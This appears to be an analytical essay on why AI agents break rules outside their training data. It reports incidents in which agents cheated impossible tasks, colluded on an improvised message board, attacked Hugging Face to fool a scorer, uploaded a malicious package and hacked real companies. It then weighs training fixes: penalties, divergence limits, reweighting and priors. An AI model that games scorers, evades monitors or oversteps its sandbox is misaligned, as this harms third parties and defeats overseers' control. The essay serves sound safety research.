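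The agents' search for ways to cheat was closely tied to tasks that may be impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Impossibility may not explain the whole difference, because agents probably also work longer on unsolved tasks, and OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the board.

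#### Precedents in training

After the incident, OpenAI searched its training records for similar behaviour and found a good deal of it. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library using only a tool that compared its outputs with the original's. The agent found a way to reach the original program, copied it, and received a positive reward. In another task, an agent had to create a social media post with a particular time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent discovered it had more control over the machine than OpenAI intended and used this to change the time.

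OpenAI says that training gave positive rewards in cases like these, and that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. Reinforcement is the most natural explanation for the increase, since OpenAI knows that the behaviour earned reward, but a changing mix of tasks or a more capable model could also have caused it. METR's investigation did not cover training, so OpenAI is the only source for this account.

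The message board had precedents too. On May 12 an agent in a training run could not open a file that its task required, so it left a note on the shared service asking other agents to upload the file. On May 13 other agents found notes of this kind and added their own. The same day, an agent in the same training experiment used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for the file, a situation very close to the toy agent's with the password. OpenAI also says it trained the research model while agents had an unintended message board and internet access.

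In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the behavior began when models generalized from its official collaboration tool, where they had learned that exchanging information with other agents helps.

OpenAI nevertheless says that the board took the models out of their typical training distribution, which is fair if "typical" means collaboration through the official tool. But that doesn't put the board outside the distribution's support, because OpenAI also says that agents used improvised channels in rare cases during training, and that training reinforced this behavior.

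| Part of the incident | Closest precedent that OpenAI reports from training | Type of violation |
|---|---|---|
| Probing the sandbox when a task is blocked | Earned reward and became more common | Unpunished |
| Exchanging messages through an improvised channel | Rare, but training reinforced it | Rare, then unpunished |
| Using a stranger's exposed credential | At least one case, in May | Rare |
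| Hundreds of agents breaking into another company's servers together | None | Unseen, or too rare to matter |

The off-support argument applies only to the last row, and even there it explains little. Proposition 1 is consistent with a model attacking an outside company or leaving it alone, and gives no reason to expect either. The rewarded cheating does give a reason to expect an attack.

An experiment by Anthropic supports this explanation. It simulated a simplified version of the attack, with a task that an agent could not complete honestly and a message board containing instructions from other agents. None of eight ordinary Claude models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic also deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encourage reward hacking. That version attacked in 38% of runs, compared with 0% for the ordinary version.

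Rewarding cheating on some tasks can therefore change what a model does in a very different situation. This is compatible with Proposition 1, because the two versions of Opus 4.8 presumably behave differently on the training tasks too, so they are not equivalent on the data. The 38% is weak evidence of how likely the real attack was, because the exploits in the simulation were deliberately easy and OpenAI's models may generalize differently from Anthropic's.

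#### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Yoshinori Watanabe published his paper on August 13, before the full investigations came out. He writes that the models reached Hugging Face's production database to retrieve the answer key, and that they had a motive to leave the sandbox because the key was within reach. OpenAI's report likewise describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

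Wijk and colleagues found a different main motive. The agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Most of them had little use for an answer key, because within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong route. OpenAI was not running such a check, so an agent that submitted its flag would have passed.

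The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. About 60 mainly sought information about the scorer or access to its code, and about 30 mainly sought solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Most agents showed some interest in both. These figures are rough, because an AI model classified the agents and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail. The agents' early success in producing flags is better evidence against the answer-key account.

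The correction affects Yoshinori Watanabe's argument that scoring by outcome cannot distinguish solving a task from retrieving its answer unless the developer builds that distinction into the reward. The agents thought that OpenAI had built it in, and that belief sent them looking for the scorer. If a developer adds a check on how agents obtain their answers, the agents may therefore attack the check. Hiding the answer key, as Watanabe recommends, would not have removed their main motive.

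The agents also knew that they were breaking the rules. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in anyway. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Anyone who read the reasoning could have identified these violations, so they do not count as unrecognized under the classification.

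The label fits some milder shortcuts better. OpenAI points out that it sometimes wants an agent to find a hidden shortcut, which makes it hard to decide during training which shortcuts to punish.

### Models that were online without being told

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) described three incidents, and the company's fuller assessment in September added a fourth. All four happened in exercises where a model, working alone, had to break into a fictional target and find a flag. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online.

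- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule, and then broke into an unrelated organization's system.
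- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work, and it went on to attack a third party.

In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation as too generous and instead blamed biased reasoning and reckless pursuit of the task.

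The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the outputs from the incident one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion at about 1% of its steps. Anthropic then replayed the moment before the model committed to the PyPI plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took out-of-bounds actions stayed at about 45%. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original upload plan, but in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

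Anthropic also searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of this behaviour. In about 0.025% of reinforcement learning episodes, the model had excused a reckless or dishonest act on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. That is rare, but a million episodes would contain about 250 such cases, enough to matter. They came mostly from computer-use tasks, some of which had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. The claim was true in training, where the websites were simulated, but false in the incident. Unlike the probing in OpenAI's training run, this behaviour became less common as training went on. Anthropic concluded that training was not obviously encouraging it, but did not find a definite root cause.

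The off-support argument fits part of this case better than it fits OpenAI's. If all of a model's training takes place in simulations, nothing it does in training can harm an outsider. A model that acts recklessly only in simulations and one that acts recklessly everywhere would then behave identically on the training data.

This reasoning works only if the real internet looks different to the model. A real website and a perfect replica send back the same text, so the model receives the same input from both, and whether anyone gets hurt depends on which one it is connected to. Mythos 5 could usually tell the difference when it saw the outputs separately, so the real internet does seem to look different to it. But Anthropic says only that many of its training environments are simulated or involve no contact with the outside world, so real systems may have been rare in training rather than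 strictly unseen.

The recklessness itself was within the support of the training distribution. Anthropic could observe reckless acts in its simulations and could have punished them there, whether or not they would have hurt anyone. Mythos 5 also did not need to be told it was offline to misbehave. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model took unauthorized actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

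Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that the company was real but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. In replays it acted against the company about 69% of the time. The rate fell to 23% when Anthropic added a notice to the company's system forbidding access, and to zero when the instructions ruled it out. Simulated training can cover questions of permission, because a developer can put the same notice on a simulated system.

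Gaps in training seem to have contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour. Anthropic had prepared some tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left them out of the released model's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake. The released model averaged about 4.1 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, and a version trained on a broader set of such tasks averaged about 2.8.

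Anthropic's pre-release tests had a related gap. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and also had no solution within its scope. Such gaps are hard to avoid because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of features. Twenty yes-or-no features of a situation give more than a million combinations. A million training episodes sampled uniformly at random from these combinations would miss about 39% of them on average, and uneven sampling would miss more.

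## Penalties, reweighting and added training situations

A developer who can describe a violation in advance can try to train it out. They can subtract reward whenever the agent commits the violation, or whenever it departs from the behaviour of a model they already trust. They can also reweight the training examples or add new situations. Only adding situations can bring an unseen violation into the support of the training distribution, but all of these methods can change what a trained model does.

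### Penalties

Suppose the toy agent now learns by reinforcement, and a monitor subtracts a penalty $P$ from its reward whenever it detects an unauthorized login. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the password turns up in a training episode, $g$ the extra reward that logging in brings, and $\delta$ the probability that the monitor detects a login. The agent asks first with probability $w_3$, so unauthorized logins change its average reward by

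$$\rho\,(1-w_3)\,(g-\delta P).$$

If the password never turns up, $\rho$ is zero, so the expression is zero however large the penalty. Training then provides no signal for changing $w_3$. If it does turn up, logging in still raises expected reward whenever $g$ exceeds $\delta P$. With perfect detection, a penalty of 1 deters logins that gain 0.5 but not logins that gain 2. If the monitor catches only one login in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain to deter it.

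Yoshinori Watanabe writes that with any finite penalty weight the constraint is "for sale". This is true if a violation can earn an unlimited reward. But many scoring rules give rewards between 0 and 1, so a violation can gain at most 1, and a finite penalty can deter violations if the monitor detects them often enough.

Developers can't just make the penalty enormous, because monitors make mistakes. Suppose a monitor wrongly reports a violation in 1% of honest episodes, and the penalty is 1,000. An honest attempt then loses an average of 10 to false reports, while success earns 1, so the agent does better by attempting nothing. Yoshinori Watanabe raises the same problem for infinite penalties.

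A large penalty can also weaken the incentive to solve the task. Suppose that, under DeepSeek-R1's scoring method, 8 of 16 attempts succeed honestly, 7 fail, and one succeeds by breaking the rule. With a penalty of 1, the violating attempt scores −1, and an honest success scores 2 points more than a failure. With a penalty of 100, the violating attempt scores −3.9, but an honest success scores only 0.04 more than a failure. The larger penalty discourages the violation about four times as strongly but removes nearly all the incentive to solve the task.

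Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, tested a moderate penalty on Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model. Each task stated a rule that the agent could obey and still finish the task, but breaking the rule earned more reward. In one task, the agent could get more work done by exceeding its limit on requests to an outside service. Shen trained one copy of the model on task reward alone and another with a penalty of 1 for any violation in the record of the attempt. In theory, obeying the rule is the best strategy exactly when the penalty is larger than the extra reward from the most rewarding violation.

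| Result on the outside-service task | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with any violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Attempts where a violation earned more than any permitted strategy could | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Work done under the small allowance (1 = all of it) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done under a larger allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

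The penalty removed most of the violations without stopping the agent from using extra requests when the rules permitted them. But each figure comes from 48 attempts, so even if the attempts were independent, a result of 0% would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. When Shen introduced the penalty after a model had learned to break the rules, the penalty only partly reversed the habit.

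These conditions suited a penalty, because violations were common in training and Shen's checks used a complete record that the agent could not alter. Outside such an environment, the detection rate $\delta$ depends partly on the agent. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents were mainly seeking information about a scorer they hoped to fool.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

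A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. Developers of language models often penalize the trained policy $\pi$ for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. They measure the distance with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

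With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. Training maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

We can work out the best policy for a single situation. Define

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}.$$

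Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $R(a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. The reference policy therefore acts as a prior, and the factor $e^{R/\beta}$ acts as a likelihood.

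The exponential has a large effect on rare acts. Suppose the reference policy commits some forbidden act one time in a million, all other actions earn equal reward, and $\beta=0.1$. An extra reward of $A$ for the forbidden act multiplies its odds by $e^{A/\beta}$.

| Reward advantage $A$ | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the act under $\pi^*$ | Divergence from the reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
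| 0.5 | 148 | 0.015% | 0.0006 |
| 1 | 22,000 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 3.3 million | 77% | 10.0 |
| 2 | 485 million | 99.8% | 13.8 |

An advantage of 1 is enough to raise a one-in-a-million act to about 2%. Developers who watch the average divergence could easily miss a change like this. Raising the act to 1% costs only

$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.000001}+0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.999999}\approx 0.08\text{ nats}.$$

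The divergence limits the worst-case tail as well as average drift, although Yoshinori Watanabe says it limits only the drift. A policy within 0.08 nats of this reference cannot commit the act much more than 1% of the time. But this limit is very loose. To keep the act below one in 100,000, the developer would have to cap the divergence at about 0.000014 nats, which leaves almost no room to learn anything else.

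If the reference policy gives an act probability zero, every policy at a finite divergence from it does too. Language models lack this protection because they give every text some probability. The penalty also applies only to situations that arise during reinforcement learning. For the toy agent, a password situation that never arises adds nothing to the reward or the divergence, so $w_3$ stays at its reference value, whether or not that value is safe. In a real network with shared parameters, training on other situations could change the behavior in that one.

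#### A trusted policy that is only an imitation

The reference policy is often a model trained to predict what people do, so it only approximates the people the developer trusts. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies the problems this approximation causes, using an ideal Bayesian imitator that learns from the actions of trusted people. The imitator gives weight to every computable hypothesis about them, with more weight on hypotheses with shorter programs.

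Their main theorem uses the same step as Proposition 1. For any hypothesis about the people and any event that has never happened, there is a second hypothesis that agrees with the first until the event occurs, and from then on predicts that the people will pursue the agent's reward by any means. The two have made identical predictions so far, so their relative weight depends only on the prior. If describing the event and the reward-seeking plan takes 20 extra bits of program, the second hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of the first. In that case, an agent that switches to the plan when the event occurs incurs at most about 14 nats of divergence over its whole lifetime.

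More observations of the trusted people hardly help. As simple events occur, the simplest one that has not yet happened can take more bits to describe, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Nobody can run this ideal imitator, so the researchers also trained real agents. In each conversation, a teacher agent received reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The language model Mixtral was both the student and the reference policy, and the teacher could diverge from the reference policy by at most 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. Starting the silence used most of the divergence, and continuing it added very little. Another language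 model preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 85%.

The experiment supports the idea that an agent can adopt a simple pattern of behaviour unlike a human's while diverging only slightly from the imitator. It does not test whether catastrophic plans are also simple enough to require only a small divergence, which would have to be true for the theorem to be alarming. The researchers proposed replacing the imitator with one that asks for help when plausible hypotheses disagree, but they knew of no practical way to build it. In 2026 Yoshinori Watanabe wrote that divergence penalties have an established record of failing in the tail, but offered no new experiments.

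### Reweighting the existing data

A developer can give some training examples more weight in the loss, or repeat rare ones. *The Off-Support Barrier* argues in Corollary 2 that such reweighting cannot affect an off-support property if the support stays the same. Its argument is that the same sets of inputs still have probability zero, so the same pairs of models remain equivalent on the data. Yoshinori Watanabe concludes that reweighting is "provably ineffective" on $B$ and that only a larger support can help.

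The argument is right about what data can identify. But training returns a particular model, and the weights can affect which one. Suppose a developer fits the line $y=ax$ to two points, (1, 1) and (2, 4), and the requirement is that the output at $x=3$ must not exceed 5. With weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ on the squared errors, the best slope is

$$a=\frac{v_1\cdot 1\cdot 1+v_2\cdot 2\cdot 4}{v_1\cdot 1^2+v_2\cdot 2^2}=\frac{v_1+8v_2}{v_1+4v_2}.$$

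| Weight on (1, 1) | Weight on (2, 4) | Slope $a$ | Output at $x=3$ | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 5.4 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.31 | 3.9 | No |

Both rows have the same support, but reweighting removes the violation whenever the first point gets at least two-thirds of the weight.

Someone could object that straight lines have no unsafe twins, so Proposition 1 never applied to them. We can meet the objection by adding a term that is zero at both points:

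$$f(x)=ax+b\,\mathrm{relu}(x-2.5)$$

Every safe model now has unsafe counterparts that behave identically on the training data. With $a=1.31$, the output at 3 is 3.9 if $b=0$ and 8.9 if $b=10$. Gradient descent that starts from $b=0$ doesn't change $b$, so it returns the same two slopes as before, and the weights still determine whether the trained model violates the requirement. Reweighting moves the model from one class of equivalent settings to another but gives no information about $b$.

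The weights matter here because a line through the origin cannot pass through both points, so training has to trade one error against the other. The curve $y=ax+cx^2$ can pass through both, with $a=0$ and $c=1$, so its output at 3 is 9 whatever positive weights the developer chooses.

#### What deep networks do with the weights

Large networks are more like the curve than the line, because they can often fit every training example. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights on the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of images that the networks labelled as dogs. This was also true for images of other things, such as ships, and for random noise.

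Changing the weights had no more effect than changing the random seed. On average, 82% of the models trained with different weights agreed about a test image, compared with 78% of the models that differed only in their seed. The first comparison used majority votes over nine seeds, which reduces noise. A penalty on large parameters restored some effect of the weights, but the size of that unrelated penalty then determined how large the effect was.

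Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this result in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. If a sufficiently wide network trains with a squared loss and a small learning rate until it fits all its examples, it computes almost the same function as it would without reweighting, including on inputs outside its training set. The theorem also covers weights that change during training, as long as they settle at positive values. Under these conditions, Corollary 2's practical conclusion is nearly right, but the reason is unrelated to the support, so reweighting also fails for on-support properties.

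Reweighting can still help when training stops before a network fits all its training data, as it often does. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Ordinary training did not separate the two rare digits until about step 183, but reweighted training had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, report that methods which keep re-estimating the weights during training perform well on large datasets. A developer has to check whether reweighting changes a particular network, because neither the corollary nor its counterexample is enough to determine that.

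### Learning for a changed distribution

An older use of reweighting is *domain adaptation*, in which a learner trains on examples from one distribution and has to perform well on another. For example, a self-driving car might train in one city and drive in another. The learner often has inputs from the new distribution but not the correct responses to them.

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that might make this possible:

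- The inputs in the two distributions are similar.
- Some rule available to the learner has a low error rate on both distributions.
- The correct response to each input is the same in both, an assumption called *covariate shift*.

They proved that no algorithm is guaranteed to learn successfully unless the inputs are similar and one rule works on both distributions, even if the third assumption holds. They also found pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, where reweighting greatly improves the result on one and badly worsens it on the other.

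In the two-point example, changing the equal weights to 0.9 and 0.1 lowers the output at $x=3$ from 5.4 to 3.9. This reduces the error from 2.4 to 0.9 if the correct output is 3, but increases it from 3.6 to 5.1 if the correct output is 9. The developer cannot determine from the two training points which case applies.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example in which the training and deployment distributions don't overlap. The inputs are points in a square. Training uses the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and deployment uses the other two. The correct answer is "yes" if the point lies in the upper half, but a learner could instead learn to answer "yes" if it lies in the left half.

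| Quarter | Used in | Upper-half rule | Left-half rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | Training | Yes | Yes |
| Lower right | Training | No | No |
| Upper right | Deployment | Yes | No |
| Lower left | Deployment | No | Yes |

The left-half rule gives the right answer for every training input but fails on every deployment input. Showing the learner the deployment inputs without their answers does not help it choose between the two rules, because both are compatible with those inputs.

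Learning becomes possible again if covariate shift holds and the training distribution covers the new one. Johansson and colleagues state the coverage condition as *sufficient support*, which requires the training density to be at least some fixed positive number $\varepsilon$ at every input the new distribution can produce. The developer can then use *importance weighting*, which weights each training example by its density in the new distribution divided by its density in training. As the sample grows, the weighted training error approaches the true error on the new distribution. The weight is undefined where the training density is zero.

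Reweighting can require many examples even when the overlap exists. Suppose one in 1,000 training situations involves passwords, but half of the situations in deployment do. Each password example then gets a weight of 500, and each other example gets about 0.5. A sample of 10,000 contains only about ten password examples, and an estimate from the weighted sample is roughly as reliable as one from 40 examples drawn in deployment. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

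These theorems also suggest a remedy, which is to give the learner some correct responses from the new distribution. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) list seven hardness results in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*. Five are impossibility results, and all of them concern learners that have no such responses. The other two are about how many examples a learner that has some needs, or how well it can estimate the error.

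### Finding the rare situations that matter

*Goal misgeneralization* is a failure in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. If training includes a few situations that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, a developer can search for them and train on them more often. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so a mouse that goes to the corner does almost as well as one that looks for cheese. The two strategies lead to different behavior only in the rare mazes where the cheese is elsewhere.

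The researchers first proved that ordinary training allows this failure. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and mazes where the cheese is not in the corner make up 1% of training, ignoring the cheese lowers the average reward by at most 0.01. A training method that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore return a mouse that always goes to the corner.

They compared this with training that minimizes the largest possible *regret*, the gap between the agent's reward in a maze and the best reward any agent could earn there. An adversary chooses the mazes with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. A mouse that ignores cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese is outside the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing them. If training gets within 0.01 of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, the agent is within 0.01 of optimal for every distribution over the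 mazes in the set.

In practice, ordinary training failed in two of the three test environments until the telling cases made up about 10% of the data. In the third, 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods worked at 1% in the cheese-in-the-corner maze. The strongest method, which could also edit mazes and had access to the exact regret, worked in every environment at every positive share the researchers tried, down to one in 100,000.

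This is strong evidence that giving rare situations more weight can work. Yoshinori Watanabe lists "rare-example upsampling" among the methods that Corollary 2 rules out, but the corollary doesn't apply here because behaviour in a rare training situation is an on-support property. It would apply only if the telling mazes' share of training were zero, when a method that can only replay mazes from the training source would have no telling mazes to replay. The editing method still succeeded at a share of zero when its edits could move the cheese out of the corner, but those edits extend the support.

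The approach also requires the developer to have a correct reward in the telling mazes and the adversary to have a good estimate of the best possible reward. In an environment with keys and chests, the editing method with a rough estimate did worse than ordinary training. High rewards were hard to reach by chance in the telling cases, so the estimates were a poor guide to which cases had high regret.

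### Adding new situations

If the training data lacks the most informative situations, somebody has to create them. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay on how training could cover high-stakes decisions, suggests adding new kinds of decision, such as whether to help a user copy the model's own parameters out of its developer's control. It also suggests varying the setting, length and wording around each decision. The essay argues that even a small proportion of such examples could help, with little downside. But the mouse experiments suggest that a small proportion may have no effect unless the developer also gives it extra weight.

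The model family determines how much of the input space one new example constrains. For the small network $f(x)=a\,\mathrm{relu}(x)+b\,\mathrm{relu}(x-1.5)$, data on $[0,1]$ fix $a=1$ but leave $b$ free. Suppose the developer adds one noise-free example with input 2 and response 2. The network's output at 2 is $2+0.5b$, so $b$ must be zero, which settles the requirement for the whole region $[2,3]$.

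A slightly larger network makes the same example much less informative. With one more hidden unit, the function is

$$f(x)=a\,\mathrm{relu}(x)+b\,\mathrm{relu}(x-1.5)+c\,\mathrm{relu}(x-2.5).$$

The new example still forces $b$ to be zero, but it leaves $c$ free. If $c=10$, the output at $x=3$ is 8, which breaks the limit of 5. In both networks, the example fixes the output at $x=2$. Anything else it fixes depends on the restriction to a particular family of models, or on which of the remaining models the training method tends to select.

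In *adversarial training*, the developer or another model searches the region for inputs where the current model behaves badly, adds them to the training data with the right responses, and trains again. For the larger network, a search would find $x=3$, and an example with response 3 there would force $c$ to zero. This targets failures that the model actually has, which random additions may miss. The search can also miss failures, though, and a more flexible network could still misbehave in a narrow gap between the added inputs. Retraining may also create new failures, or lead an agent into situations that the previous version never reached.

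Someone must also know the right response to each added situation. The developer of the toy agent can easily label the password case, because a careful engineer would ask first. Cases like hidden shortcuts are harder to label, because OpenAI sometimes wants its agents to find them. The essay also warns that if the added examples teach a goal that conflicts with the rest of the training, a model capable of reasoning about its own training might eventually reason its way out of that goal. The essay offers no experiment to support this argument, but it is a reason to make the added examples consistent with the other rewards.

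Training with a penalty can reduce violations on tasks the training left out, but it may not eliminate them. Shen trained models on software-repair tasks and then tested them on a resource-allocation task. Models trained on task reward alone committed profitable violations in 45.2% of attempts, compared with 27.4% for models trained with the penalty.

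## Writing the safety property into the prior

A penalty can act only on situations that come up in training, but a prior puts weight on whole parameter settings, which also determine what a network does in situations that never come up. If the data cannot distinguish a safe network from an unsafe one, a developer could try giving the unsafe one very little prior weight.

This works in the small network $f(x)=a\,\mathrm{relu}(x)+b\,\mathrm{relu}(x-1.5)$, where the data fix $a=1$ and a violation means $b>4/3$. If the prior for $b$ is normal, centred on 0 and independent of $a$, more data never change the probability of a violation, so the developer can set that probability in advance by choosing the standard deviation.

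| Standard deviation of the prior for $b$ | Chance that $b>4/3$, after any number of examples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% |
| 0.28 | About 1 in a million |

Yoshinori Watanabe nevertheless concludes that priors have "poor leverage" over safety constraints. He relies partly on a theorem from singular learning theory, but that theorem is about a different quantity. The rest of his case, about whether anyone could write down the right prior, is stronger.

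### Parameters that the data leave free

Econometricians have long worked with models in which different parameter settings give the same distribution of data. *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998) showed that a Bayesian can always analyse such a model with a proper prior (one whose total weight is finite), but that for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior. In the small network, $b$ is such a quantity. If the developer tried to avoid the choice by spreading the prior for $b$ evenly over all real numbers, the posterior would be just as flat, and the probability of a violation would be undefined.

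The data can still change the distribution of $b$ if the prior makes $b$ depend on $a$. Suppose both have standard normal priors with a correlation of 0.8. Once the data have established that $a=1$, the distribution of $b$ has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6, and the chance that $b>4/3$ rises from 9.1% to about 19%. With a correlation of −0.8, that chance falls to about 0.02%. The whole difference comes from the correlation the developer assumed. Poirier's point still holds, because under the positive correlation the quantity $b-0.8a$ keeps its prior distribution however many examples arrive.

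Kline and Tamer (2016) describe models of this kind by a parameter that the data can determine and an *identified set* of possible values for the rest, which "exhausts the information" in the data about them. Here the data determine $a$, and the identified set for $b$ is every value the architecture allows. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, worked out the large-sample form of the posterior and used it to compare Bayesian intervals with frequentist ones. In the small network, a Bayesian with a standard normal prior reports a 95% probability that $b$ lies between −1.96 and 1.96. A frequentist who wants a guarantee for every possible $b$ cannot exclude even $b=1{,}000$. The Bayesian interval is much narrower only because of the prior, so it is no evidence that training is unlikely to produce a network with $b=10$.

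### The free energy and the learning coefficient

The theorem behind the "poor leverage" claim concerns the *free energy*. Take the probability that the model gives to the whole training set, average it over the prior, and take the negative logarithm:

$$F_n=-\log\int\prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

A lower free energy means that the model and prior together gave the data a higher probability. Sumio Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, gives its form for large $n$, under technical conditions:

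$$F_n=n L_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O_p(1)$$

Here $L_n(w_0)$ is the average training loss of a best-fitting setting, and $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. The multiplicity $m$ is a whole number. It equals 1 in the examples below, so its term disappears there. The last term stays bounded as $n$ grows.

The $\lambda\log n$ term comes from the prior probability of the settings that fit nearly as well as the best one. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability of the settings whose average loss gap $K(w)$ is below $\varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$, $V(\varepsilon)$ shrinks like $\varepsilon^\lambda$, apart from a logarithmic factor when $m$ exceeds 1. With $n$ examples, the settings that fit nearly as well as the best one are those with a gap below about $1/n$. Their prior probability is roughly $n^{-\lambda}$, and its negative logarithm is $\lambda\log n$.

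For the small network, $K=(a-1)^2/(6\sigma^2)$, so the gap is below $\varepsilon$ when $a$ is within $\sigma\sqrt{6\varepsilon}$ of 1. Dividing $\varepsilon$ by 100 makes this interval 10 times narrower, so $\lambda=1/2$. A two-parameter model with a single, well-determined best fit has $\lambda=1$, half its number of parameters. The network's $\lambda$ is lower because $b$ does not affect the fit.

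A smooth, positive prior does not change $\lambda$. If one prior is everywhere between a tenth of another and ten times it, their volumes $V(\varepsilon)$ differ by at most a factor of ten and shrink at the same rate. The two free energies differ by at most $\log 10\approx 2.3$ at every $n$, while $\lambda\log n$ grows without limit. Yoshinori Watanabe says that the likelihood washes out the prior "at leading order".

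That is correct, but it does not limit what a prior can do about safety. Reducing the standard deviation of $b$ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of a violation from 9.1% to 0.4%. This leaves $\lambda$ at 1/2 and, because the likelihood does not contain $b$, does not change the free energy either. The learning coefficient determines how well the posterior predicts new examples from the same source, with an expected extra loss of about $\lambda/n$ per example. It does not determine which of several equivalent networks the posterior favours, and the prior has its full effect on that choice. Yoshinori Watanabe relies on this himself in his sketch of Proposition 1, writing that "only $\varphi$ can move the posterior" among equivalent settings.

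Even for the free energy, the leading-order terms can take very large samples to dominate. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician who applies the theory to neural networks, said that the prior's contribution was "not insignificant" at the sample sizes in his group's experiments on a small model.

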